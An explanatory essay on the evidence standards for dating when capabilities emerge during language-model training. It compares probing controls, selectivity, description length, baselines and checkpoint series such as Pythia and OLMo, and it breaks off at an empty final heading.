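# Evidence standards for claims that capabilities emerge at particular points in training

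## Two claims that one training curve can suggest

A large language model acquires its abilities during training. At each training step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its predictions improve slightly. A full run takes anywhere from tens of thousands of steps to more than a million, and developers save copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model. Researchers measure these checkpoints and report when the model acquires grammar, arithmetic or the moral connotations of words. How much such a report establishes depends on what they measured.

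Researchers often measure with a probe, a small classifier they train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. The activations are the lists of numbers that each of the model's layers produces for every token. The model's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, followed a common procedure. He averaged the activations over each sentence at one layer, trained a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) to tell two kinds of sentence apart, and scored it on sentences held back from its training. If the probe beats suitable baselines, the information is readable at that layer.

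Below, "probe" always means a classifier on a model's activations. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a developer's report on a model for mathematics and search, uses the word differently. Its "short-SFT probe" tracks training by briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint and then running ordinary benchmarks, which tests what the model can do after a little extra training.

### Five sentences for one curve

Take an invented example. A researcher wants to know when a model learns to check sums. She writes several hundred statements, half of them true ("17 + 5 = 22") and half false ("17 + 5 = 24"), runs them through every checkpoint, and trains a fresh probe each time to separate the true from the false. At step 0, before any training, the probe is right 50% of the time, as a coin would be. Accuracy climbs, and at step 1,000 it stands above 70% for the first time. She now has to write a sentence under the plot. Her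 options, from the most modest upwards:

1. This probe passes 70% by step 1,000.
2. Other reasonable probes show the same rise.
3. The model uses the information.
4. The model can check sums from then on, and could not before.
5. Models trained this way gain the ability at about that point.

The curve shows only that this probe passes 70% by step 1,000, and that step depends on the threshold the researcher picked. A measure's onset is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold, and different measures on the same model can have different onsets.

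A probe-robustness claim is that other reasonable probes show the same rise, meaning that the pattern keeps its stated features when somebody changes the probe, its data, the layer or the threshold. This is a claim about measurement. A dated capability claim is that the model can check sums from that point in training onward, and could not before. It concerns what the model would do if asked, for example, whether 17 + 5 is 24. A capability here means success at a defined task, at a stated level, under a stated way of asking, and this definition does not involve probes.

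Reblitz-Richardson's single-author preprint reports a real curve much like the invented one. A probe was trained on OLMo-2 1B, at 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart, to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". Its mean accuracy across layers passed 70% at step 1,000. Reblitz-Richardson says this date shows how soon moral vocabulary becomes separable from neutral vocabulary, but not how soon the model encodes moral meaning across several words. The date can also depend on the choice of threshold, because one table in the preprint lists the accuracy at step 1,000 as 0.760 and another lists it as 0.731. Both figures are above 70%, but with a 75% threshold the two tables would have given different dates.

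### Why neither claim implies the other

Even if ten different probes all show true and false sums becoming separable at step 1,000, the model may still answer "true" to every sum. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), a single-author preprint, documents similar gaps between probe results and model outputs in small models trained on eight algorithmic tasks. Billa counts a task as acquired once accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row, then looks at the last checkpoint before that. At that point, the smallest model, with 405,000 parameters, copied none of its five-digit strings correctly, while a probe on its final layer predicted the right token 81% of the time.

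Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since the model had to get the whole string right while the probe earned credit for each correct token. But at 81% accuracy per digit, about a third of five-digit strings would be entirely right if errors were independent, and the model got none. Other rows of the same table are weaker evidence. An 85-million-parameter model already added correctly 48% of the time at its "before" checkpoint, so in that case "cannot yet perform the task" means that it scored just below the pass mark. Billa also warns that a probe can score well on some tasks when the model's weights are still random, which is why probe scores need controls.

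The implication also fails in the other direction, because researchers can date a capability without a probe. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave models a prompt with one correct continuation and looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct. This test doesn't show whether a probe would have shown a rise at the same step. Disagreement between probes also leaves the capability date open. Reblitz-Richardson built a harder test in which the moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Four random splits of the same sentence pairs gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, even though the model and its checkpoints were identical. The onset of the averaged curve, step 5,000, is therefore an unreliable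 date for the probe, but the choice of split doesn't affect what the model could do with such sentences at that step.

The dated capability claim also has two parts, that a model gains a capability at a certain point in training and that it keeps the capability from then on. The second part can be false even when the first is true. In Billa's tests, Pythia-410M reached 28% on a logical deduction task at step 100,000 and later dropped to 4%.

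The two claims are easy to conflate, even in careful teaching material. A course page from the Bau Lab, which studies the internals of neural networks, includes an exercise called "When Do Puns Emerge?". Students test whether each checkpoint can complete a pun, and also find the checkpoint at which a pun probe passes 70%. A table on the page correctly distinguishes probe accuracy, which measures when a concept becomes linearly accessible, from ablation, which measures when a component becomes necessary. Timing alone cannot show necessity, but a few paragraphs later the page describes a circuit (a group of components that work together) as "likely necessary" for a task if it forms when the capability emerges.

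### Interventions and seeds

To claim that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change something inside the model, usually activations or attention heads, and see how the output changes. An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head can form before the ability it later supports, so finding the head doesn't show that the model has the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that after a billion tokens of training, OLMo-2 already had heads that attend to the previous token, which copying relies on, but still got no benefit from seeing a sequence repeated.

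Three interventions recur in this literature.

- Ablation disables a component, for example by setting a head's output to zero, to see what depends on it.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run or checkpoint into another, to see whether the behaviour comes with them. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first checkpoint that passed a test and put them into the checkpoint just before, which had failed it. Patching several heads together recovered most of the missing performance.
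- Steering adds a chosen direction, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, to the activations in order to push the output one way.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, another single-author preprint, steered Pythia models of six sizes, at eight checkpoints each, along the direction that a probe had found. In 43 of the 48 combinations, the effect was indistinguishable from that of steering in a random direction, although the probes were close to perfect in all 48. This shows that a good probe score alone is not evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer. It does not prove that the models don't use the information, because they might use it along some other direction.

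A claim about models trained this way in general needs evidence from more than one training run. Each run starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines those weights and often the order of the data. (A probe has its own seeds, as the four random splits showed.) *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows three models of about a billion parameters, each trained once. The study can date events in those three runs, but it can't show how far the dates would move if someone trained the same models again with different seeds.

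### Public series of checkpoints

Outsiders could do little of this work before 2023, because developers usually released only the finished model, if they released anything. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared the model families then in use and found that GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with 30, while BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, have 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models between 70 million and 12 billion parameters: one at step 0, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The training text is also public, and all the models were trained on it in the same order, so a researcher can work out exactly what text a given checkpoint had been trained on.

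Each Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 falls at about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later added nine more seeds at each of five smaller sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of about 7,000 new checkpoints. The seeds were added partly because conclusions from single runs can mislead.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the other frequently used series, and it covers much longer training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 because, as far as its authors knew, no better open model under 10 billion parameters came with enough checkpoints. OLMo-2's first public checkpoint is at 1 billion tokens, and its main training stage ends at about 4 trillion. The newer *Olmo 3* (2025) release includes every stage,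 checkpoint and datapoint. The checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) runs from step 0 to step 1,413,814 for the first stage of OLMo 3 alone. Step 1,000 is less than 0.1% of the way through that stage, so a step number means little without information about the run.

A study may also use only a few of the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers a broad sample of nine models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families, but uses about 20 checkpoints for each, roughly one for every 20 billion tokens. Changes that happen between one of these checkpoints and the next all look simultaneous.

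Checkpoint files can also be wrong. Xun compared digital fingerprints of the weights and found a widely copied public version of Pythia-2.8B in which checkpoints with different labels had identical contents. A researcher who measured those checkpoints would have plotted a flat stretch caused by the duplicate files rather than by training.

### Emergence in one run and emergence across sizes

"Emergence" became a common word in this field through plots that compare separate models, rather than one model during training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on a test of simple arithmetic until the version with 13 billion parameters. As *Large Language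 Models and Emergence* (2025) recounts, later work showed that some of these jumps become gradual under a more continuous score, and researchers still disagree about how sudden they are.

A curve across model sizes doesn't plot training steps, so it can't show when a capability emerged within a run. But emergence across model sizes is connected to emergence during training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that the same scaling curve could look smooth or abrupt depending on the choice of seed. Baherwani and colleagues then examined how abilities developed during training, using ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between runs, and some of the small models never learned it. A small model that lacks an ability at the end of training may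 just have stopped training too soon or had an unlucky seed. From here on, emergence means a change during one training run.

### What a mistaken date costs

Developers who test for dangerous abilities during training have to decide which checkpoints to test. If they date a capability by a probe curve that rises later than the ability does, perhaps because the probe is too simple or sits at the wrong layer, they will test too late. Ordinary testing can also detect an ability late. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a late checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B that solved 2.5% of a set of arithmetic word problems gained 79.5 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. A much earlier checkpoint gained less than half a point from the same training. Whether the late checkpoint already had the ability depends on how much extra training the definition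 of the capability allows, but a developer who had concluded that it could not do arithmetic would have badly underestimated what someone with the weights could get out of it.

A probe that rises early causes a different problem. In Xun's study, the probes scored at least 0.990 from step 1,000, the first checkpoint tested, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Xun concludes that probes are good sensors but poor means of control, and warns against safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) that measure readability and then assert control. The warning seems right, but the praise for probes as early-warning sensors is harder to accept for this purpose. A probe already near its maximum at step 1,000 would not have shown a developer that the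 model's answers went from near chance to mostly right over the next 142,000 steps.

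## What a probe score shows at a single checkpoint

A linear probe turns one layer's activations for an example, h, into a prediction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write that prediction as

softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A holds one set of weights per class, b adds a constant to each class's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, instead solve for the weights in a single step:

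W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds one example's activations, the matching row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is more flexible because it puts one or two layers of adjustable units between the activations and the answer, so it can also learn nonlinear boundaries.

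A probe's score can depend on how the examples are split between training and testing. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed Pythia models for subject number, which determines whether "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" or "is". It kept prompts with the same noun on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not score well by recognising a noun from its training.

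Suppose a probe for true and false sums gets 90% of its test examples right. The checkpoint's activations may distinguish true sums from false ones, but the probe may also have learned much of the task itself from the labels, or the data may contain a surface cue. For example, if the researcher made the false sums by adding a random positive amount to the correct answer, the false answers are larger on average, and a classifier given only the last number will do better than chance.

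### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured the probe's own contribution by giving it a second task that it could solve only by memory. In the real task, part-of-speech tagging, the probe used the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to choose one of 45 tags (noun, verb and so on) for each word. Most words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe can score well by recognising the word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" whatever its role in the sentence.

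To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and relabelled the corpus, so that each occurrence of a word carried that word's random tag. "Walk" might become a preposition wherever it appears. Since grammar doesn't predict these tags, a probe has to learn them word by word. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracts:

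selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the MLP could memorise almost any set of tags, its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Drastically shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the usual remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

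Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gives the probe easier access to word identity, which helps with tagging. Two checkpoints of one model can differ in the same way, with accuracy higher at one and selectivity higher at the other.

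One weakness of the method is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, because a probe can memorise tags for words only as well as it can tell the words apart. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe got 69.58% of the random tags right on the trained model and 45.71% on the untrained one, although its capacity was the same in both cases.

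*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This overstates the evidence, because giving each word a random tag only tests whether the probe memorizes words. A probe that exploits sentence length or position can also have high selectivity.

### Controls for other shortcuts

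Some recent studies have designed controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is more than position alone can explain.

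The researcher might give each answer to the sums a random label, for example by labelling every statement ending in 22 "true" and every statement ending in 24 "false". A probe that learns these labels easily could also be memorising answers in the real task.

Shuffling labels from example to example is a weaker control. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels for a parity task scored between 49.8% and 50.2% across ten shuffles and three model seeds, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Luck clearly doesn't explain that result. But in ordinary text, shuffling gives the same word different labels in different places, so the probe has no consistent mapping to memorise. Even a probe that could memorise a huge number of words is therefore almost certain to score at chance on shuffled labels.

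The word-based control can also be pointless. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that it doesn't apply to probes for character counts if no word appears in both the training and the test data, because memorising words then doesn't help on the test. This seems right about memory, although such a split doesn't by itself rule out cues such as word length. Subtracting the control score anyway can make the probe look better than it is. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) scored probes on short word sequences by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The training and test sequences did not overlap, and the control scores were all negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score.

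### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much data or how complex a probe is needed to reach a given accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A true-or-false label therefore takes 1 bit when the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, and about 0.15 bits when it gives it 90%.

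In the version that is easier to run, the online code, Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each when there are K classes. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the labels run out. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

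where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations separate the classes cleanly, the probe picks up the rule from a few examples and the total stays short. A probe that has to memorise one word after another needs far more data before its predictions save anything, so the total is long even if its final accuracy is just as high.

Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the real and random tags of Hewitt and Liang. At the word-embedding layer, where each vector represents a word without its context, an MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was never shorter for them. Description length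 also varied less across the probe's random seeds, whereas the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers sometimes changed with the seed.

Description-length probing can be used throughout a training run, and van der Wal and colleagues report a description-length ratio alongside an accuracy-type score at every checkpoint they probed. But the method does not protect against surface cues. If false sums tend to have large answers, a probe can learn that pattern from a few examples, and the description length will be short.

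### Why a perfect probe would show nothing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. A model computes its activations from the sentence it receives, and processing can lose information about a sentence but can't add any. If different sentences always produce different activations, nothing gets lost either, because in principle one could work back from the activations to the sentence. In symbols,

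I(T; R) = I(T; S)

where T is the property, S the sentence, R the activations, and I the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. With a perfect probe, then, activations would do exactly as well as the raw text. The result would be a fact about the language and would reveal nothing about BERT, the model they studied.

The argument is an even bigger problem for training curves. A network with random weights will normally also give different sentences different activations. The text "17 + 5 = 24" contains everything needed to find that the sum is false, so by this reasoning the activations at step 0 do too. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score at every checkpoint.

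Researchers usually defend probing as a measure of how easily a probe of limited capacity can extract information from a model's representations. Training can make extraction easier even though it can't add to the information in the input sentence. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Description length is one attempt at such a definition, and using a fixed class of simple probes is a cruder one.

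They also advise choosing the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. This works for estimating mutual information but not for dating a change, because the closer a probe comes to perfect accuracy, the less room its score has to rise during training. Their objection that selectivity penalises memorisation is stronger, since memorisation is a real part of knowing a language. Low selectivity doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, because it may have learned which words are verbs. But a claim that the model represents a word's role in its sentence needs evidence of more than memorised words.

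### Untrained models and single words

The untrained-model baseline runs the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training that layer achieved almost nothing. Selectivity showed a larger difference, with 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, description length also showed a clear difference, with 294 kilobits for an untrained first layer and 192 for the trained one.

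The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper recommends that researchers test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis and state the uncertainty.

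Pythia already includes an untrained baseline at step 0, but it is easy to beat. Hewitt and Liang, and Voita and Titov, kept ELMo's trained word vectors in their baselines and randomised only the layers after them. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, and their MLP probe's tagging accuracy fell from 94.01% to 47.89%. The models and data differ, so the gap between the ELMo baseline's 96% and GPT-2's 48% isn't a clean measurement, but it suggests that trained word vectors account for a large part of the score. A later checkpoint could beat step 0 comfortably because its word vectors have improved, even if its upper layers have learned nothing about the property.

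A word-only baseline deals with that possibility. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each activation with a fixed vector for the word, c(R), and calculated

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where H is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, that remains once the vector is known. English part-of-speech tags start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Word vectors from fastText, which ignore the sentence, left 0.39 bits, and BERT's activations left 0.23. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Over eleven languages, BERT beat fastText in only five. On a task that depends more on context, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by no more than about 12%.

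For data made of whole statements, the baseline should cover more than single words. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on benchmark questions, requires comparisons with random labels and with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. He and colleagues trained a probe on the prompt tokens alone, in addition to using a step-0 baseline and a probe on random numbers. For the sums, the researcher would train a classifier on the raw digits. If that classifier reaches 85% by detecting large answers, a probe that scores 90% beats the baseline by only five points.

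### Repeating the controls at every checkpoint

Since control accuracy depends on the activations, it can change as the model trains. Take an invented case with two checkpoints.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the real task | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on the control task | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Selectivity | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Accuracy barely changes between the two checkpoints, but selectivity more than doubles. A researcher who ran the control only at the earlier checkpoint, and subtracted that control accuracy of 0.75 at both, would get a selectivity of 0.17 at the later checkpoint and conclude that little had changed.

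Of the 0.17 rise in selectivity, 0.02 comes from higher accuracy on the real task and 0.15 from lower accuracy on the control, so it would also be a mistake to report that the property became much easier to read. Memorising words has become harder for the probe, so memorisation is a less likely explanation of the later score. A date taken from the selectivity curve might therefore mark a change in how the model represents word identity. Readers can check this only if the study publishes both accuracy curves.

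In OLMo-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B, Li and Subramani found that probe accuracy at identifying a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") was highest at early checkpoints and tended to fall with more training. Selectivity, which is probe accuracy minus accuracy on a control task, gradually rose, so control accuracy must have fallen faster. For grammatical endings such as the past tense, probe accuracy was already high at the earliest checkpoints, but selectivity climbed quickly over the first few.

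Control scores don't always move this much. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, they changed very little throughout training. On two grammatical tasks in that study, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every checkpoint. A rule that required selectivity above zero would give no onset for either task. The study instead uses the interval with the steepest rise, so it can still date the onset.

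Description lengths, and baselines built from a checkpoint's own word vectors, also have to be recomputed at each checkpoint. A classifier trained on raw text only has to be trained once, because the text doesn't change, so its score can be plotted as a fixed line across all checkpoints.

### What a controlled result licenses

The researcher can rule out the shortcuts she tested for if her linear probe at step 1,000 beats the digit classifier, the untrained model and the word-only baseline, and does far better on the real labels than on random ones. She would learn less from a failure. *Excess Separability* points out that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that a linear probe could not find the property where she looked.

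Given her positive result, she can claim that a linear probe can read the truth of these sums from this layer at step 1,000. Her claim should state the checkpoint, the class of probe and the data.

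## What agreement between probes establishes

A single controlled result comes from one kind of probe on one dataset, so the researcher studying sums next tests whether her pattern depends on those choices. She can replace the linear probe with an MLP, write a new set of statements, read another layer or token, move the threshold, or retrain the probe from a different seed. If the pattern comes back each time, she has evidence for a probe-robustness claim.

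The claim that a result is "robust across probes" is too vague to test because it leaves out the pattern and the choices the researcher varied. A testable version would be "Accuracy rises between step 0 and step 5,000 for linear probes at layers 6 to 12, on three separately written sets of statements, with ten probe seeds each."

| Feature | Example of a claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
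| Direction of change | Accuracy rises over the first 5,000 steps | A reasonable probe whose accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Order of acquisition | Short sums become readable before long ones | A reasonable pair of probes that reverses the order |
| Layer profile | The middle layers give the best accuracy | A probe that does best at the first or last layers |
| Onset | Accuracy passes 70% at about step 1,000 | A probe that passes 70% much earlier or later |

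Evidence for one feature of a capability's emergence is not evidence for the others. For example, every probe a researcher tries could show a rise, while no two show it starting at the same point in training.

### One rise, two dates

Suppose that the readable information about the sums grows at a perfectly steady rate. Call it z, and let z = t/10,000 at training step t, so that z goes from 0 at the start to 1 at step 10,000. Two probes turn this same quantity into accuracy:

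A = 0.5 + 0.45 × min(1, 4z)

B = 0.5 + 0.3z

Probe A is sensitive and reaches its ceiling of 95% accuracy at step 2,500. Probe B, which might sit at a worse layer, climbs slowly to 80%. Probe A passes 70% at about step 1,100, but Probe B doesn't until about step 6,700.

Nothing special happens in the model at either step. The gap of more than 5,000 steps comes entirely from the probes. Moving the threshold doesn't remove it, because B takes six times as long as A to reach any level that both reach. At a threshold of 85%, B has no onset. Rescaling each curve to its own range still leaves a large gap, since A makes half of its total gain by step 1,250 and B by step 5,000.

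Probe A also stays flat from step 2,500 onwards, while z quadruples. Any number of probes at their ceilings will agree with one another, but their agreement gives no information about timing. This happens with real models. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes on 164 two-way contrasts had a median accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained model, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the end of training, so such scores can't put the trained checkpoints in order.

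Even a single probe can give two dates for when a concept emerges in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* compares the steepest rise in a probe's selectivity with the first clear peak in Concept Energy. Concept Energy measures how strongly the model's prediction error depends on the directions that encode a concept, as identified by the probe's weights, relative to the same figure for a control task. The peak came before the rise for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B.

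### Early studies of syntax and semantics

Researchers who probed models during training in 2020 and 2021 disagreed about the order in which models acquire different kinds of knowledge. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a 12-million-parameter relative of BERT, for a million steps. They ran linear probes for two syntactic tasks, tagging parts of speech and labelling phrases, and two semantic tasks, coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic role labelling (who did what to whom). At layer 8, probe performance on all four tasks followed a similar course, and the researchers concluded that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop simultaneously.

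*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021) found that syntax came first in RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. Probes for syntactic tasks reached their best scores within 30 to 60 epochs, or passes through the training text. Probes for semantic roles and for named entities, such as people and organisations, kept improving after that.

The two studies used different models, training texts and probes, so the conflict could have several causes. Part of it seems to be that Chiang and colleagues compared the general course of the curves, while Nikoulina and colleagues compared when the curves peaked. By peak time, the ALBERT results don't look simultaneous either, since the two syntactic tasks stopped improving after about 100,000 steps and semantic role labelling peaked at around 150,000.

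In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa from scratch, saved about 62 checkpoints, and measured the model's grammar with linear probes and a benchmark called BLiMP. BLiMP tests whether the model gives "These casseroles disgust Kayla" a higher probability than "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Both measures improved early, and the researchers count this agreement as stronger evidence than either measure alone. That seems right, because BLiMP uses no trained classifier that could succeed by memorizing. But the two measures reached 97% of their best performance at different points, the probes after 20% of training and BLiMP after 36%.

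The same study shows why the word "reasonable" qualifies "probe" in the table above. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues tried MLP probes, which scored far higher than linear ones even on a RoBERTa with random weights. In some cases they scored almost as high as they ever would, so their curves would have been nearly flat. That doesn't refute the rise in the linear probes' scores, since a probe that can do most of the task by itself is a poor tool for tracking changes in the model. But researchers who claim robustness have to state which classes of probe the claim covers, preferably before anyone sees the curves.

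Later work offers some support for syntax coming first. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested the outputs of Pythia-12B and two other models on expressions like "not to mention" and found that the models learned the form before the meaning, but it covered only this one family of expressions. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that BERT-style models learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of training. But one of the two studies it cites for that figure is the study by Liu and colleagues, so the survey shouldn't count as separate evidence.

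### Probes that share a mistake

Agreement between probes is weakest as evidence when they were all trained on the same flawed data. Suppose again that the false sums tend to have larger answers than the true ones. The researcher trains ten probes, linear and MLP, at five layers, and all ten pass 70% accuracy at step 1,000. They may all be detecting large numbers. If so, step 1,000 is roughly when the model's activations began to separate large numbers from small ones, and the probes' agreement is not evidence of when the model began checking sums.

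A standard formula shows how little the extra probes add. If each of n probes has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the probes' errors are independent (ρ = 0), ten probes cut the variance to a tenth. If ρ = 0.9, they cut it only to 0.91 of the original, and no number of probes can bring it below 0.9. Extra seeds and layers increase n but do little to lower ρ. For that, she needs data with different flaws, such as a set in which the false answers are too small as often as they are too large.

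Probes for syntax may have had a shared flaw of this kind. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) trained two kinds of syntactic probe on the activations of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where invented words keep the grammar but remove the meaning. The results suggested that the probes had relied partly on patterns in word meaning to find the syntax. If so, further syntactic probes trained on ordinary sentences can't settle whether syntax or semantics develops first, because they partly measure semantics.

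Tests of the model's outputs avoid the flaws of a probe's training data, but they all depend on the readout, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In Pythia, He and colleagues found that the readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Several output tests could improve together in that window because the readout had improved, even if the earlier layers already held the information.

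### Moral words and moral meaning in OLMo-2

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B, the source of the step-1,000 onset for moral words, illustrates these distinctions well because he varied the data and kept the type of probe fixed. At each of 37 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens), he trained a linear probe on each of four sets of sentence pairs and averaged its accuracy over the model's 16 layers. He also measured the accuracy of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a sentence contains, on each set.

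| What differs within a pair | Example | Bag-of-words accuracy | Onset (70%) | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word | betrayed / greeted | 0.86 | step 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One word of praise or blame | excellent / terrible food | 0.80 | step 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | lied to protect / to humiliate | 0.63 | step 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical form | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 0.59 | step 6,000 | 0.77 |

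All four curves rise, so the direction of change is robust to the choice of dataset. Moral words have the earliest onset, followed by moral meaning and then grammar, which exactly matches the order in the bag-of-words column. Reblitz-Richardson points this out himself and accepts that the order can't distinguish a representation that develops late from a dataset in which single words are less predictive of the label.

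The bag-of-words column also weakens the case for the earliest onset, at step 1,000. At that step, the probe for moral words was at most 76% accurate, while the bag-of-words classifier was 86% accurate. The model's activations were therefore less useful for this task than the words alone. If the probe had been required to beat the bag-of-words baseline, the onset would have been later, between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

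Grammar emerges last in this study but came first for Nikoulina and colleagues because the two studies tested different things as "syntax". Nikoulina and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging, which is easy for anyone who knows the words, while this study tested whether two words had been swapped, which can't be detected without information about word order. The order of the last two rows is also uncertain within this study, because two of the four splits of the context-dependent pairs gave an onset of step 7,000, later than the onset for grammar, and the grammar probe had only one split.

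### The transfer test

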